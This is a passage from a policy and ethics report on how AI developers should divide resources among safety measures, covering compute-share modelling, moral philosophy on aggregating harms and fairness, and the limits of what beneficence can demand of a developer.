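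Gan tested the objection by assuming that each unit of safety compute advances capability a fifth as much as a unit of capability research. With a constant safety share of 14.5 per cent, this raised the probability of catastrophe only slightly, from 58.1 to 58.7 per cent. Faster progress also lowers the cost to customers, and a regulator who knew this in advance could have used the saving to fund more safety work, reducing the probability by 5.4 points. If Gan's assumptions are roughly right, the overlap is a reason to measure how much safety work advances capability, but only a weak reason to fund less of it. The assumptions don't cover a company that labels pure capability research as safety work and gains no safety knowledge from it.

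A constant minimum may also time the effort badly. The AI Futures Project's own criticism is that holding capability research to a fixed share slows progress mainly at lower levels of capability. It would rather slow down late in the takeoff, when the danger is greater and smarter AI can help with safety research. In Gan's best plans, most of the extra safety work happens early. Slowing down and spending on safety are different measures, but the best time for both depends on how much AI improves safety research. Gan's baseline assumes no improvement, and he calculates that safety research would have to become more than three times as productive during the takeoff before its share of compute should grow relative to the customers' share.

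The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, prefers a conditional rule. IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* proposes identifying the kinds of automated AI research that could pose severe risks and setting a threshold for each. The government would wait until a company crossed a threshold before encouraging it to move resources to serving users, building applications or making further automation safer. This avoids the cost of a permanent minimum if the danger never appears. But if Gan is right about timing, a developer that waited for the threshold would start its extra safety research late, when that research could protect against less of the danger.

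## Moral philosophy: whom to protect when not all can be protected

A developer may have to leave some people unprotected, however large its safety budget. Decision analysts and economists mostly add up harm without asking who suffers it. Many moral philosophers think this leaves something out when protecting one person means leaving another unprotected.

Suppose a budget covers only one of two measures. The first would save 600 people from death, and the second would save 400 others. All 1,000 are strangers to the person deciding, equally well off and equally likely to live long lives if they survive.

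### Do the numbers count?

People who want to maximise total benefit would save the 600, because 600 deaths are a greater loss than 400. The best argument for saving the 600 is based on equality. In *Innumerate Ethics* (1978), Derek Parfit argues that we save the larger number because we give equal weight to saving each person: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more."

The main objection concerns trivial harms. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) describes a choice between saving Ann from a terminal illness and sparing any number of other people a mild headache. If only total harm matters, enough headaches would outweigh Ann's life, which many people find absurd.

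In *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), the philosopher John Taurek rejects adding up losses. He imagines owning a drug that could save either David, who needs all of it, or five others, who need a fifth each. If all six were strangers, he would toss a coin to give each an equal chance, and he would do the same if the choice were between one person and fifty. He would presumably also toss a coin between the 600 and the 400.

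Taurek's central argument is that nobody suffers the combined loss of a group. If five people die, each loses his own life, and his loss is no greater because four others die too. In a fire, Taurek would rescue five valuable objects rather than one, since together they are worth more to him. But he cares about a person's loss because of what it means to that person, so he compares losses one person at a time.

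Taurek also argues that if David owned the drug, he could keep it without wronging anyone. Taurek infers that a third party may take David's side, so nobody has a duty to save the five. Parfit replies that David's permission to save himself doesn't extend to third parties. Similarly, a man might be allowed to save his own arm rather than a stranger's life, but a bystander who would lose nothing should save the life. Taurek thinks the bystander may save the arm, which most people would find harder to believe than the claim that numbers count.

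Parfit also argues that suffering can be added up. Fifty headaches in one life involve more suffering than one headache, even though nobody feels all fifty at once, and the same is true of fifty headaches spread across fifty people. This answers the objection that such totals are meaningless, but it doesn't prove that anyone has a duty to minimise them.

Frances Kamm and T. M. Scanlon try to justify saving the larger group without adding up losses. Scanlon's theory, contractualism, holds that an act is right if it is justifiable to every individual, so it compares people's claims in pairs. In the example, 400 people in the larger group balance the 400 in the smaller one, and the remaining 200 break the tie. If the decision-maker tossed a coin instead, those 200 could complain that their presence had made no difference. Critics suspect that this argument still relies on adding up losses, because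 none of the 200 has a stronger claim than anyone in the smaller group.

### Lotteries

John Broome treats fairness as separate from the total good. He holds that fairness requires satisfying people's claims in proportion to how strong those claims are. When a benefit cannot be divided, each person should get a chance of receiving it in proportion to their claim. All 1,000 people here have equal claims, so fairness favours a coin toss. But Broome accepts that a large enough gain in lives can outweigh fairness.

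In another lottery, each person gets one ticket and everyone in the winner's group is saved. The larger group then has a 60 per cent chance of rescue.

| Method | Chance for each of the 600 | Chance for each of the 400 | Average number saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save the larger group | 100% | 0% | 600 |
| One ticket per person | 60% | 40% | 520 |
| Toss a coin | 50% | 50% | 500 |

The 60/40 lottery gives the smaller group a real chance of being saved, but on average it saves 80 fewer people than always choosing the larger group. Parfit grants that it is in a way unfair for people to die because they happen to be in the smaller group. But he calls this bad luck, and argues that making more depend on luck will not get rid of bad luck.

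A lottery is easier to defend when the groups are almost the same size. *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities* gives the example of 1,000,000 people and 1,000,001. A coin toss saves half a life fewer on average than always choosing the larger group, and the fairness of equal chances might outweigh that loss. One can therefore support lotteries for near-ties without accepting Taurek's view that numbers never count.

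Broome's account also has the awkward implication that a decision-maker who saved nobody would be perfectly fair. In a passage quoted in *Treating Broome Fairly*, he says that fairness is perfectly achieved when all candidates get the same amount of a good, even if they get none. Fairness alone therefore can't justify spending anything on safety. Critics also doubt that anyone could measure claims precisely enough to set the odds of a weighted lottery.

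### When the harms are unequal

The positions differ more when one group faces a much smaller harm. Suppose the second measure still saves 400 lives, but the first now prevents either 60,000 people from becoming permanently bedridden or 600 million people from losing access to their email for a day. Assume being permanently bedridden is half as bad as dying, and a million lost days of email are as bad as one death. The first measure then prevents harm equivalent to 30,000 deaths in one case and 600 in the other, so the totals favour it over saving 400 lives in both.

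| Position | 600 deaths or 400 deaths | 60,000 bedridden or 400 deaths | 600 million without email or 400 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise total benefit | Save the 600 | Help the 60,000 | Help the 600 million |
| Taurek | Toss a coin | No duty either way | Probably save the 400 |
| Chances in proportion to each person's claim | 50/50 | 67/33 in favour of the 400 | Almost certainly save the 400 |
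| Pairwise comparison with tie-breaking | Save the 600 | Save the 400 | Save the 400 |
| Limited aggregation | Save the 600 | Help the 60,000 | Save the 400 |
| Strict priority to the worst off | Save the 600 | Save the 400 | Save the 400 |

Limited aggregation is the view that whether claims should be added together depends on how strong they are. Kamm first outlined the position, according to *On the Moral Importance of Numbers*. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, develops it to explain the common judgements that we should save a large number of people from being permanently bedridden rather than save one from death, and that we should save one from death rather than any number from a very minor harm. His principle adds up only relevant claims, those that are strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim.

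In *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, Voorhoeve (2015) decides which claims are relevant by asking whether we could sympathise with someone who put their own claim first. We might sympathise with someone who saved himself from being bedridden for life rather than save a stranger's life, but not with someone who let the stranger die to keep his email.

This view matches many people's intuitions, but it can make decisions depend on irrelevant facts. Suppose that a broken finger is relevant to a lost leg, and a lost leg is relevant to a death, but a broken finger is not relevant to a death. A thousand broken fingers might then outweigh one lost leg. If one threatened death is added to each side, the deaths seem to cancel out, but the fingers no longer count because there is a death on the other side, so the view favors saving the leg. *On Limited Aggregation* is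 a leading critique of such views. Part of the debate is about which rival claim to compare a claim with when deciding whether it counts.

Pairwise comparison has a similar problem. *Counting the Numbers Fairly* (2012) describes an arrangement that gives Tom, Dick and Harriet 1, 2 and 3 units of well-being, and another that gives them 3, 1 and 2. The arrangements seem equally good. But moving from the first to the second gives Tom 2 more units and takes only 1 from each of the others, so the strongest individual claim favours the move. The same reasoning then favours moving to 2, 3 and 1, and from there back to the first arrangement, so someone who always followed the strongest claim would never settle on one.

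Giving priority to the worst off means asking both how badly off people would be and how much they would gain from help. Parfit separates the two with a choice between saving one person with arthritis from blindness and saving many blind people from arthritis. Blindness is the greater harm, but without help everyone would end up with both conditions, so the one person would be no worse off than the others. Parfit doubts that we should save the one person no matter how many others we could help instead. He adds that past suffering counts, so we should ask whose life as a whole would go worst.

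Strict priority can require giving the worst-off person a tiny benefit even when everyone else would lose enormously. A milder version gives extra weight to benefits for people who are badly off, though it is hard to justify a particular weight. If the 400 in the original example were already much worse off than the 600, this version would favor saving them if each of their lives had more than 1.5 times the weight of each of the other lives.

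### Same people or different people

In all these cases, helping one group means not helping another. AI hazards don't always divide people in this way. Suppose that one measure lowers everyone's risk of dying from an engineered pathogen by 3 in 100,000, and another lowers the same people's risk of dying in a cyberattack by 2 in 100,000. If nothing else distinguishes the measures, everyone has reason to want the first, so no one's claim competes with anyone else's and even Taurek would have no reason to toss a coin. The developer can seek the largest total reduction in risk.

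Real hazards rarely affect everyone equally. A pathogen may be deadliest to old people, and an attack on hospitals mainly endangers patients. The measure with the larger total benefit can therefore be worse for some people than the alternative, so fairness matters again.

Taurek discusses a coast guard captain who can evacuate only one end of a volcanic island. Suppose 600 islanders will be in the north and 400 in the south, but nobody knows who will be where. A policy of rescuing the larger group gives each islander a 60 per cent chance of rescue, while a coin toss gives 50 per cent. Taurek accepts that all the islanders could agree to the first policy, and that this agreement would justify the captain in heading north.

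The agreement is much harder to reach if 400 people already live in the south. They would have no chance of rescue under the same policy, and Taurek thinks they could reasonably hold out for a fairer policy, lower payments towards the ship or some other compensation. Parfit would rather have the people who benefit pay the others' share, which makes the payments fair without saving fewer people.

When a developer can't protect everyone, protecting the larger group benefits most people over time if the people in the smaller group change from one decision to the next. But if the developer always builds its filters for English first, speakers of smaller languages lose every time and may never receive the benefit that was supposed to make the policy acceptable to them. The developer could reserve some resources for them or compensate them.

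Taurek thinks the private owner of a drug may favour his friends, but the captain of a rescue ship may not, because the islanders he is evacuating have equal claims on the ship. An AI developer should not be treated like the drug's owner, even though it owns its budget, because its own products create many of the hazards.

### Before or after anyone knows who will suffer

Most people whom an AI system might harm can't be named in advance. Contractualists disagree about whether this weakens their claims. Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, would judge claims ex ante, or before the outcome, by what each person can expect from a policy. In his example, as Rüger presents it, a virus will kill a million children unless they receive one of three vaccines:

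- Vaccine 1 saves every child but permanently paralyses one of each child's legs.
- Vaccine 2 gives each child a 99.9 per cent chance of full recovery and a 0.1 per cent chance of death.
- Vaccine 3 fully protects 999,000 children but is certain to fail for 1,000 children whom doctors can already identify.

About 1,000 children would die with either vaccine 2 or vaccine 3. Someone who judges complaints ex post (by the outcome) prefers vaccine 1 to both, because a child who dies has a stronger complaint than one with a paralysed leg.

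Frick would choose vaccine 2 over vaccine 1, but not vaccine 3. To illustrate the reasoning, Rüger supposes that a healthy life is worth 10 and a life with one paralysed leg is worth 8. Vaccine 2 is then worth 9.99 to every child, so anyone choosing for a single child would pick it. That reason can't be given to the 1,000 children whom vaccine 3 is certain to fail. Scanlon originally judged claims ex post but later changed his position, crediting Frick's work.

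Rüger objects that Frick's approach gives too much importance to whether we can identify the victim. In Rüger's example, a villain holds 26 hostages in separate boxes and will either kill the one in the weakest box or disfigure the other 25, lowering the value of each of their lives from 10 to 9.5. If we can see that Zeta is in the weakest box, contractualists say we should save her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being in the weakest one. The expected value of each life is then about 9.62 if the villain kills one hostage and 9.52 if he disfigures 25, so Frick's approach favours letting him kill one. Rüger finds it implausible that hiding the hostages should change what is right.

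The disagreement could affect which risk a developer addresses. Suppose a company can either fix a leak that would reveal the addresses of 50 informants, whose enemies would almost certainly kill them, or remove a one-in-a-million risk of death from each of 100 million other people. The second measure would prevent about 100 deaths. An ex ante contractualist would protect the informants, because each faces almost certain death. If the 100 million risks are independent, someone is almost sure to die whichever measure the company chooses, so an ex post contractualist who breaks ties by saving more people would choose the second.

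The 100 million might instead face a single disaster with a one-in-a-million chance of killing them all. The expected number of deaths is still 100, but probably nobody will die, so an ex post contractualist needs a further rule for discounting unlikely outcomes. Extinction caused by loss of control is this kind of risk, so neither approach settles how much of its budget a developer should spend on preventing it. *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* proposes counting both the harms that occur and the risks people have to live under, but a developer would still have to decide how much weight to give each.

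### What triage can teach

For decades, doctors have had to choose whom to treat when they cannot treat everyone. *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions* (Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel, 2009) assesses eight principles and concludes that none is enough on its own. The last column of the table below gives a suggested nearest equivalent of each principle for an AI developer.

| Principle | Persad and colleagues' verdict | Nearest equivalent for a developer |
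|---|---|---|
| Lottery | Include | Drawing lots between nearly equal measures |
| First come, first served | Exclude | Funding measures in the order people proposed them |
| Sickest first | Exclude | Starting with the worst hazard, even if no measure helps much |
| Youngest first | Include | No close equivalent |
| Save the most lives | Include | Protecting the most people |
| Prognosis, or years of life saved | Include | Counting how much each person gains |
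| Usefulness to others | Include only in some public health emergencies | Protecting staff or systems on which other safeguards depend |
| Reward for past sacrifice | Include only for irreplaceable people who suffered serious losses | Priority for people harmed while helping to make systems safer |

First come, first served, one of the two rejected principles, favours people who are well informed, can travel quickly or have connections, even though it looks neutral. A developer that funds proposals in order of arrival similarly favours whoever has the easiest access to its managers. The other rejected principle, treating the sickest patient first, ignores how much treatment would help and can neglect someone who is healthier now but will later be worse off. A developer that always tackles the most alarming hazard would likewise ignore how much its work would reduce the risk, and could neglect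 a hazard that is less serious now but will later be worse.

The accepted principles can still conflict. Persad and colleagues describe a choice between saving one 20-year-old, who would live another 60 years, and three 70-year-olds, who would live another 10 years each. Saving the most lives favours the three 70-year-olds, while saving the youngest first or the most years of life (60 against 30) favours the 20-year-old. Persad and colleagues recommend a "complete lives" system, which combines priority for younger people with prognosis, the number of lives saved, lotteries and usefulness to others. Critics say that it discriminates against children by favouring people between 15 and 40, and that it gives too little guidance in central cases.

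Lotteries have a limited role in this system. Persad and colleagues value them because they are quick, hard to corrupt, and keep small differences between roughly equal patients from having drastic effects. During the Covid-19 pandemic, experts recommended random selection among patients with similar prognoses, according to *Lottery or Triage?*, but health systems have rarely used it. In the discussions reported in *Should age matter in COVID-19 triage?*, participants rejected a lottery as inappropriate when lives were at stake. They preferred first come, first served, then worried that it favoured people with better access to hospitals. A developer that used a lottery to choose among AI risks would need to explain why, though the participants' discomfort doesn't show that lotteries are unfair.

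Triage is a better guide to weighing principles than to estimating risks, because doctors, unlike many developers, often know how similar cases turned out.

### A fair way to decide

People who can't agree on principles may still agree on a fair way to make the decision. This is the premise of Norman Daniels and James Sabin's "accountability for reasonableness", a framework for setting priorities in healthcare. It has four conditions, which *Priority setting in developing countries health care institutions* sets out:

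- Relevance: the decision rests on evidence and principles that fair-minded people can agree are relevant.
- Publicity: the public can see the decision and the reasons for it.
- Appeals: people can challenge the decision, and the institution can revise it.
- Enforcement: voluntary or public regulation ensures that the institution meets the other conditions.

A developer could meet the first condition by explaining its choice in terms of how many people each measure would protect, how much and at what cost. It could meet the second by publishing both the hazards it had decided not to work on and those it had addressed. Some details could help an attacker, so it might show those only to independent reviewers. An appeals process would let staff and affected groups submit new evidence before a release. For enforcement, someone other than the executives who want the release would need the power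 to require a reply.

Hospitals have found parts of this difficult. *Communication of bed allocation decisions in a critical care unit* notes that two earlier studies of intensive care units found weaknesses in publicity and appeals. Researchers have also paid more attention to whether the procedure was followed than to what it achieved. Of the 16 evaluations of priority-setting processes in *Evaluating healthcare priority setting at the meso level*, 11 used only procedural criteria. The evidence therefore better supports using the framework to expose poor reasons than to save more people. A developer could meet all four conditions and still choose a measure that doesn't work.

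### Ties, parity and picking

Even a careful procedure may fail to identify a clearly best option. Parfit thinks comparisons of suffering are rough even in principle. Ruth Chang goes further in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), arguing that two options can be comparable even though neither is better and they are not exactly equal. She calls such options "on a par".

A small improvement to one option can show whether two options are equal or on a par. Suppose that a developer can't choose between a measure that protects hospital patients from cyberattacks and one that protects voters from manipulation. If the two are exactly equal, making the first slightly cheaper should make it the better choice. If they are on a par, the developer may still have no reason to prefer either. Some philosophers instead attribute such cases to vagueness in the word "better". In practice, it matters whether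 the developer simply doesn't know which measure is better, because further tests could reveal that but would not remove parity.

Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser's *Picking and Choosing* (1977) distinguishes choosing an option for a reason from picking one when no reason favours it over the others. A shopper facing identical tins of soup has reason to take a tin but no reason to prefer any particular one. Similarly, a developer facing tied hazards has good reason to address one of them, even if singling out mass manipulation would be arbitrary, as the colleague in the earlier example objected.

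Once the developer has chosen a measure, it should not keep switching. Suppose measure A is on a par with measure B, and B is on a par with a slightly worse version of A. Switching from A to B, and then from B to the worse version of A, can seem harmless at each step but leaves the developer with a worse measure than it started with. Learning who will lose out is not always a reason to switch either. Rüger imagines two equally good vaccines, each certain to fail for a different, unknown 1,000 children. If we pick one at random and then learn the names of the children it will fail, switching to the other would be an unnecessary "second lottery" that sacrifices a different 1,000.

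An arbitrary choice between two risks is permissible when the available evidence doesn't favour addressing either one, gathering better evidence would not be worth the effort, and the developer actually spends the resources on one of them. A manager can make the choice if the same people would benefit either way, but drawing lots is better if different groups would benefit, because a manager's supposedly arbitrary pick may reflect convenience or favouritism.

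Often, though, a developer is better at reducing one of two equally serious hazards. Suppose two developers each have a week to spend on safety. The first can prevent 8 units of harm from biological misuse or 4 from cyberattack, while the second can prevent 3 or 6. If each works on the hazard it is better at reducing, they prevent 14 units together. If each picks at random, they prevent 10.5 on average, and half the time they both work on the same hazard and neglect the other.

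Specialising by skill is better in such cases, provided that someone checks what the specialists leave out. A company's skills partly reflect whom it chose to hire, and hazards that mainly affect people who aren't its customers may attract few specialists anywhere. If every developer specialises in cyber defence, another week of work on biological misuse could achieve more than another week on cyber defence, even if the people doing it have less experience.

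## Moral philosophy: how much sacrifice can be required

A developer has to decide which people to protect and how much it is obliged to sacrifice for them. Moral philosophers have debated the second question for half a century, mostly by asking how much a well-off person must give to strangers who would otherwise die. Their arguments are about individuals giving to charity, so they apply to a developer only if a company's losses matter morally in the way a person's do.

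### Singer's principle

Peter Singer's *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972) discusses nine million refugees from East Bengal. Keeping them alive for a year would cost about £464 million, and all donors together had given about £65 million. Singer's premises are that suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad, and that if we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. For example, someone who sees a child drowning in a shallow pond should wade in, even if their clothes get muddy. Singer thinks that neither distance nor the presence of other possible helpers changes this duty, so people in rich countries must also pay to save the refugees.

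Singer's principle can require large sacrifices in total, even though each one is smaller than the harm it prevents. A second or third child's life is also worth more than a set of clothes, so the duty to help continues after the first rescue. Singer accepts that people must keep giving until another gift would cause them or their dependants as much suffering as it relieved, which would leave them nearly as poor as the refugees.

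He also offers a moderate version, which lets people refuse if they would have to sacrifice anything morally significant. In a later postscript, he concedes to the philosopher John Arthur that this makes the duty too easy to avoid, since a person could sincerely regard fashionable clothes as morally significant.

This report earlier defined a materially limiting cost as one that forces a developer to give up something of comparable importance. That definition is close to the strong version of Singer's principle, under which a developer could refuse a useful measure only if its cost was materially limiting. Under the moderate version, a delayed launch might be enough to justify refusing.

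### One sacrifice at a time, or all together

Suppose that each $200 gift saves a life and someone has already made 100 such gifts. To decide whether they must give another $200, we could weigh only that gift against the next life, as if it were their first, or we could also consider the $20,000 they have already given. According to Jeffrey Brand-Ballard's review of Garrett Cullity's 2004 book *The Moral Demands of Affluence*, Cullity calls these the iterative and aggregative approaches. Under the iterative approach, the person may stop only when they are so poor that losing another $200 would be a serious loss.

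Cullity first makes the case for the iterative approach. We should help a person because he needs help, and our having helped others does not make his need any smaller. Asking only what we owe the needy as a group would ignore that they are separate people. This reasoning leads to what Cullity calls the Extreme Demand, which is that we must keep contributing until there are no more lives to save, or until our share of the cost of saving one more would by itself be a large enough sacrifice to excuse refusing.

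He then argues that this demand undermines itself:

1. Part of our reason to save a drowning man is his interest in friendships, personal projects and life in a community.
2. We can't have a duty to help someone get a thing because he wants it if it would be wrong for him to have it. If a gangster's gun jams, we should not fix it.
3. If the Extreme Demand is correct, it is wrong for the man to pursue friendships and projects beyond the little that a life devoted to helping others allows.
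4. His interest in them would then give us no reason to save him, and the argument for the Extreme Demand would lose its starting point.

Cullity concludes that duties to help the needy make sense only if living a fulfilling life is not wrong. We may therefore keep any good so important that other people would have a duty to help us keep it. *Requirement* (2004), a chapter of his book, describes this view as "not puritanical" but still demanding, because it does not justify many other kinds of personal spending.

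Brand-Ballard objects to step 2. Suppose a man drops a bag of diamonds in a river, some his own but most stolen. His interest in his own diamonds is still a reason to retrieve the bag, even if the theft is a stronger reason not to. Likewise, a drowning man's friendships are still a reason to save him, and nothing outweighs that reason, because letting him drown would not free any help for anyone else. At most, the Extreme Demand implies that rescuers should save more generous victims first. If this objection succeeds, Cullity's argument for the iterative approach is stronger than his argument against it.

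A developer taking the iterative approach would ask whether the burden of the next measure is materially limiting, while one taking the aggregative approach would ask this about the total burden of all its measures. Twenty measures that each slow development by 1 per cent could pass the iterative test but fail the aggregative one. The analogy is imperfect in three ways.

Measures can be judged one at a time while still accounting for what earlier ones used up, because up-to-date shadow prices reflect it. Under the aggregative approach, past sacrifices can also count even when the next measure requires very little. If a company gave up half its profit for safety last year and has idle evaluators today, shadow prices give it no reason to refuse more work, whereas a person who had given up that much might be excused from doing more.

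The philosophers are also discussing losses to the helper. Even Singer would not require a developer to replace one safety measure with another that protects just as many people. The objection that morality is too demanding arises only when the developer itself would lose something, such as profit or market position.

Finally, someone can be excused from making a sacrifice even when it is less bad than the harm it would prevent. Most people would excuse someone who refused to lose both arms to save a stranger, even though a life is worth more than two arms. Cullity's excuse may therefore apply well before a sacrifice becomes materially limiting.

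### Rescues that never end

Travis Timmerman, in *Sometimes there is nothing wrong with letting a child drown* (2015), argues that the pond example misleads us because we imagine it as a rare event. In his own example, hackers take $200 from Lisa's bank account every five minutes until she reaches the bank. On the way she passes hundreds of ponds, each with a drowning child, and each rescue takes about five minutes. An hour of rescues would save 12 children and cost her $2,400. Once she enters the bank, the remaining children drown. The same thing happens every day for the rest of her life.

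Timmerman's argument has three premises:

- Lisa's position is more like that of a well-off donor than a single encounter at a pond is, because there are always more lives to save.
- If Singer's principle is true, Lisa may never stop the hackers early to keep money for anything much less important than a child's life.
- Lisa may do so at least once, for example to visit the theatre one time in her remaining 80 years.

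It follows that Singer's principle is false. Timmerman leaves open how many children Lisa must save, but is inclined to think she must save a great many.

Singer could reply that intuitions about such cases are unreliable. Timmerman answers that the pond would then be no better as evidence, since it also relies on an intuition about a case. This answer defeats the argument from the pond, but Singer could still find the principle plausible in its own right, as Timmerman acknowledges in a footnote. The conclusion is also narrow, because allowing Lisa one theatre visit in 80 years refutes only a principle without exceptions. A slightly weaker principle could still require her to give up nearly everything she has. Her case therefore gives little support to a developer that rejects most precautions that require only a small sacrifice.

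In *The Rules of Rescue* (2023), Theron Pummer considers the sacrifices a person makes to help others over a whole life. He assumes that the sacrifice involved can justify refusing to help, and that the total sacrifice across a series of rescues matters as well as the sacrifice each one requires. Someone who constantly faces rescues that require only small sacrifices may therefore decline some of them, though not all, while someone who meets one drowning child in a lifetime has no such excuse. According to a review of the book, Pummer relies heavily on intuitive responses to stylised examples, so his explanations are of limited value to people who respond differently. Another difficulty is practical, because people can excuse inaction today by pointing to sacrifices they expect to make later and then never make them.

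Another way to limit the total is to set a cap, so that beneficence never requires sacrifices that together exceed a certain level. *Give Till It Hurts?* attributes this approach to several philosophers, including Cullity, and argues that it is flawed. One problem is that a person who had reached the cap would be allowed to let a child drown to keep their shoes dry. Similarly, a developer that had used up the 5 per cent of compute it reserved for safety could ignore a dangerous flaw even if fixing it took almost no further compute. The cap could allow exceptions for rescues that require little sacrifice, but all of Lisa's rescues are of this kind, so the cap would no longer limit her total.

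### When others do not help

In *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000), Liam Murphy argues that helping others is a collective responsibility, and that it is unfair to ask people who do their part to make up for those who don't. He thinks the size of the demand is the wrong thing to complain about. According to a review of the book, his "compliance condition" is that nobody who complies should have to do more than they would if everyone complied.

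Suppose ten equally rich people can save 100 lives at $200 per life. If all ten take part, each pays $2,000 to save ten people. If five refuse, Murphy's condition still requires only $2,000 from each of the others, and 50 people die. Singer's principle would require the remaining five to pay $4,000 each, unless that meant sacrificing something comparable to the lives they saved.

Singer had already considered a version of this argument, in which £5 from everyone would be enough for the refugees, so nobody has to give more than £5. He replies that the conclusion holds only if everyone else actually gives £5. *Fair Shares and Others' Responsibilities*, a 2008 post on the blog Philosophy, et cetera, makes probably the best objection, which is that if helpers should not suffer because other people fail in their duties, neither should those in desperate need, whose suffering is much worse. Cullity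 adds that those who are still willing to help can form a new group and divide the remaining work fairly, which raises each person's share again.

A developer might use Murphy's argument to limit its contribution to a shared project, such as research on detecting engineered pathogens, when its rivals contribute nothing. It could reasonably complain about those rivals, but that doesn't explain why possible victims should bear the loss. The argument is also a poor fit for work that only one company can do. A developer that leaves its own servers unsecured can't say that it has done its share and that the rest belongs to its rivals. Nor can a developer cite Murphy just because its total contribution is large, since his condition limits only unfair additions to a person's share.

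### Doing less good at the same cost

Even when a sacrifice is large enough to be optional, people may not be free to make it in whatever way they like. Joe Horton's "The All or Nothing Problem" (2017) describes a case in which two children face a deadly threat. You can do nothing, sacrifice your arms to save one child, or sacrifice your arms to save both. Two judgements seem plausible:

1. You may do nothing, because losing your arms is such a great sacrifice.
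2. It is wrong to save only one child, because saving both would cost you no more.

If one option is permissible and another is wrong, it seems you should take the permissible one. So if you are not going to save both, you should apparently save neither. This conclusion is hard to believe, because a child who could have lived would die.

Horton's solution depends on what you are willing to do. If you are willing to lose your arms to save one child, you can't cite that loss as a reason for not saving both, so you ought to save both. If you won't save both, you should still save one. In *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing* (2019), Pummer finds two difficulties with this solution. First, nobody who made such a sacrifice would have gone beyond their duty, because their willingness would have made it a duty. Second, a selfish person who is unwilling to help anyone would be required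 to do less than someone who is willing to help but hesitates.

Pummer instead rejects the step from the two judgements to the conclusion. He imagines that you can press one button to save 100 children, or a second to save the same 100 and also prevent another child from losing a foot. Pressing either button will drop you into a pit of burning coals. You may refuse to press either, and pressing the first is wrong because the second does more good for the same sacrifice. But it would be absurd to say that if you won't press the second, you must let all 100 die. Pummer concludes that you ought to either choose the best option or do nothing, but if you aren't going to choose the best, you may choose the next best or do nothing.

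Kerah Gordon-Solmon (2020) also holds that someone who sacrifices her arms has a duty to save both people, because her interest in keeping her arms was the only one that entitled her to refuse.

Suppose a company can spend 40 evaluator-hours on a weak biology filter that removes 2 units of harm or on a better one that removes 9 and protects the same people. If 40 hours is too small a sacrifice to excuse doing nothing, the company should build the better filter, and if its managers refuse, it should at least build the weak one. The all-or-nothing problem arises only if the work requires so large a sacrifice that the company may refuse to do it at all. On Horton's view, a company willing to make that sacrifice would have to build the better filter, while an unwilling company may do nothing. A company could therefore reduce its obligations by being less willing to help, which is a good reason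 to prefer Pummer's view. On his view, critics can say that the weak filter is the wrong choice without implying that the company should have built nothing.

The two filters must impose the same burden, including any extra refusals or delay, but they need not protect the same people. Pummer thinks it is wrong to sacrifice your arms to save one child when you could have saved five others instead, although Taurek would presumably toss a coin to decide whom to save. Pummer acknowledges that some philosophers reject the premise that it is wrong to do much less good when doing more requires no extra sacrifice.

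### What latitude allows

Many philosophers, following Immanuel Kant, regard helping others as an imperfect duty. This duty requires us to make other people's welfare one of our aims but leaves some choice about when, whom and how much to help, whereas a perfect duty, such as keeping a promise, requires a particular act. A doctor can devote her spare time to a malaria charity and do nothing for literacy without failing in her duty to help others.

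This latitude lets a developer concentrate on biological misuse and cyberattack and leave mass manipulation to others, if it has no clearly better use for its resources. But a developer that may decline to help on any one occasion is not thereby permitted to decline on all of them. A student who must attend eight of ten seminars can miss any particular one, but not all ten. A developer that postpones work on manipulation every quarter because the timing is bad will have done none by the end of the year. If it has a similar excuse for every other hazard, it does not really aim to help others.

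An AI developer may not notice at any single meeting that it keeps postponing aid, because each refusal may be reasonable. It could instead decide in January how much of this work to do that year, and count every postponement against that commitment. It should also distinguish duties to aid people from duties not to harm them, which usually leave much less latitude.

A developer's freedom to choose which risks to address conflicts with Pummer's view when one use of the same resources would do far more good. The conflict seems easiest to settle when both options address the same hazard. If two biology filters cost the same, the freedom to choose a focus is hardly a reason to build the weaker one. A developer has more freedom to choose between hazards that nobody can rank, because there may be no answer to which choice does more good.

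### Can a company claim these limits?

Most of these limits protect people, who each have only one life. Lisa's theatre visit matters because she would otherwise spend the rest of her life pulling children from ponds. A company has no pleasures or friends, and it does not suffer when it becomes poorer. Cullity's argument is especially hard to extend to companies, because it allows people to keep what others would have a duty to help them save. Hardly anyone thinks that strangers have a duty to preserve a company's market share for the company's own sake.

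On the other side, people own companies, work for them and depend on their products. Years of 80-hour weeks on safety work would take a great deal from employees, who have families and projects of their own. Some shareholders may rely on the company for their pensions. Managers are also spending other people's money, so they may not be free to give it away as they could their own.

These are good reasons to count the losses of everyone affected, but they do not give the company a further claim of its own. If a safety programme costs $100 million and the loss falls equally on a million shareholders, each loses $100, which is a weak excuse for leaving someone in mortal danger. If the same programme puts 300 people out of work, each of them has a much stronger complaint. The developer could meet that complaint by paying them compensation, which would move the cost to people who would barely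 notice it. Owners also cannot escape their obligations by hiring managers, because they cannot authorise managers to refuse a sacrifice that they had no right to refuse themselves.

A company could also argue that it must stay profitable to keep doing safety work. Singer allows for something similar when he notes that giving away 40 per cent of national income might slow an economy so much that it gave less in total than it would have at 25 per cent. Because the company's argument rests on consequences, it needs evidence that the company would spend its later profits on safety and that whoever replaced it would do less. The company would also have to count the harm its products might cause while it stayed in business.

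## Law and ethics of hazards one creates

The main objection to applying the ethics of rescue to AI developers is that they often create the danger themselves. A model that can help someone make a pathogen is a danger only because somebody built it, whereas the passer-by in Singer's example did not push the child into the pond. Someone who endangers ten people and protects four of them has still endangered the other six, while a passer-by who can save only four of the ten may have done nothing wrong.

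The objection is stronger for some hazards than for others. If a developer's model finds a flaw in a hospital's software, the flaw already existed, and reporting it is a kind of rescue. If the developer then releases the model to people who could use it to exploit such flaws, the release makes the hospital's position worse.

### Doing and allowing harm

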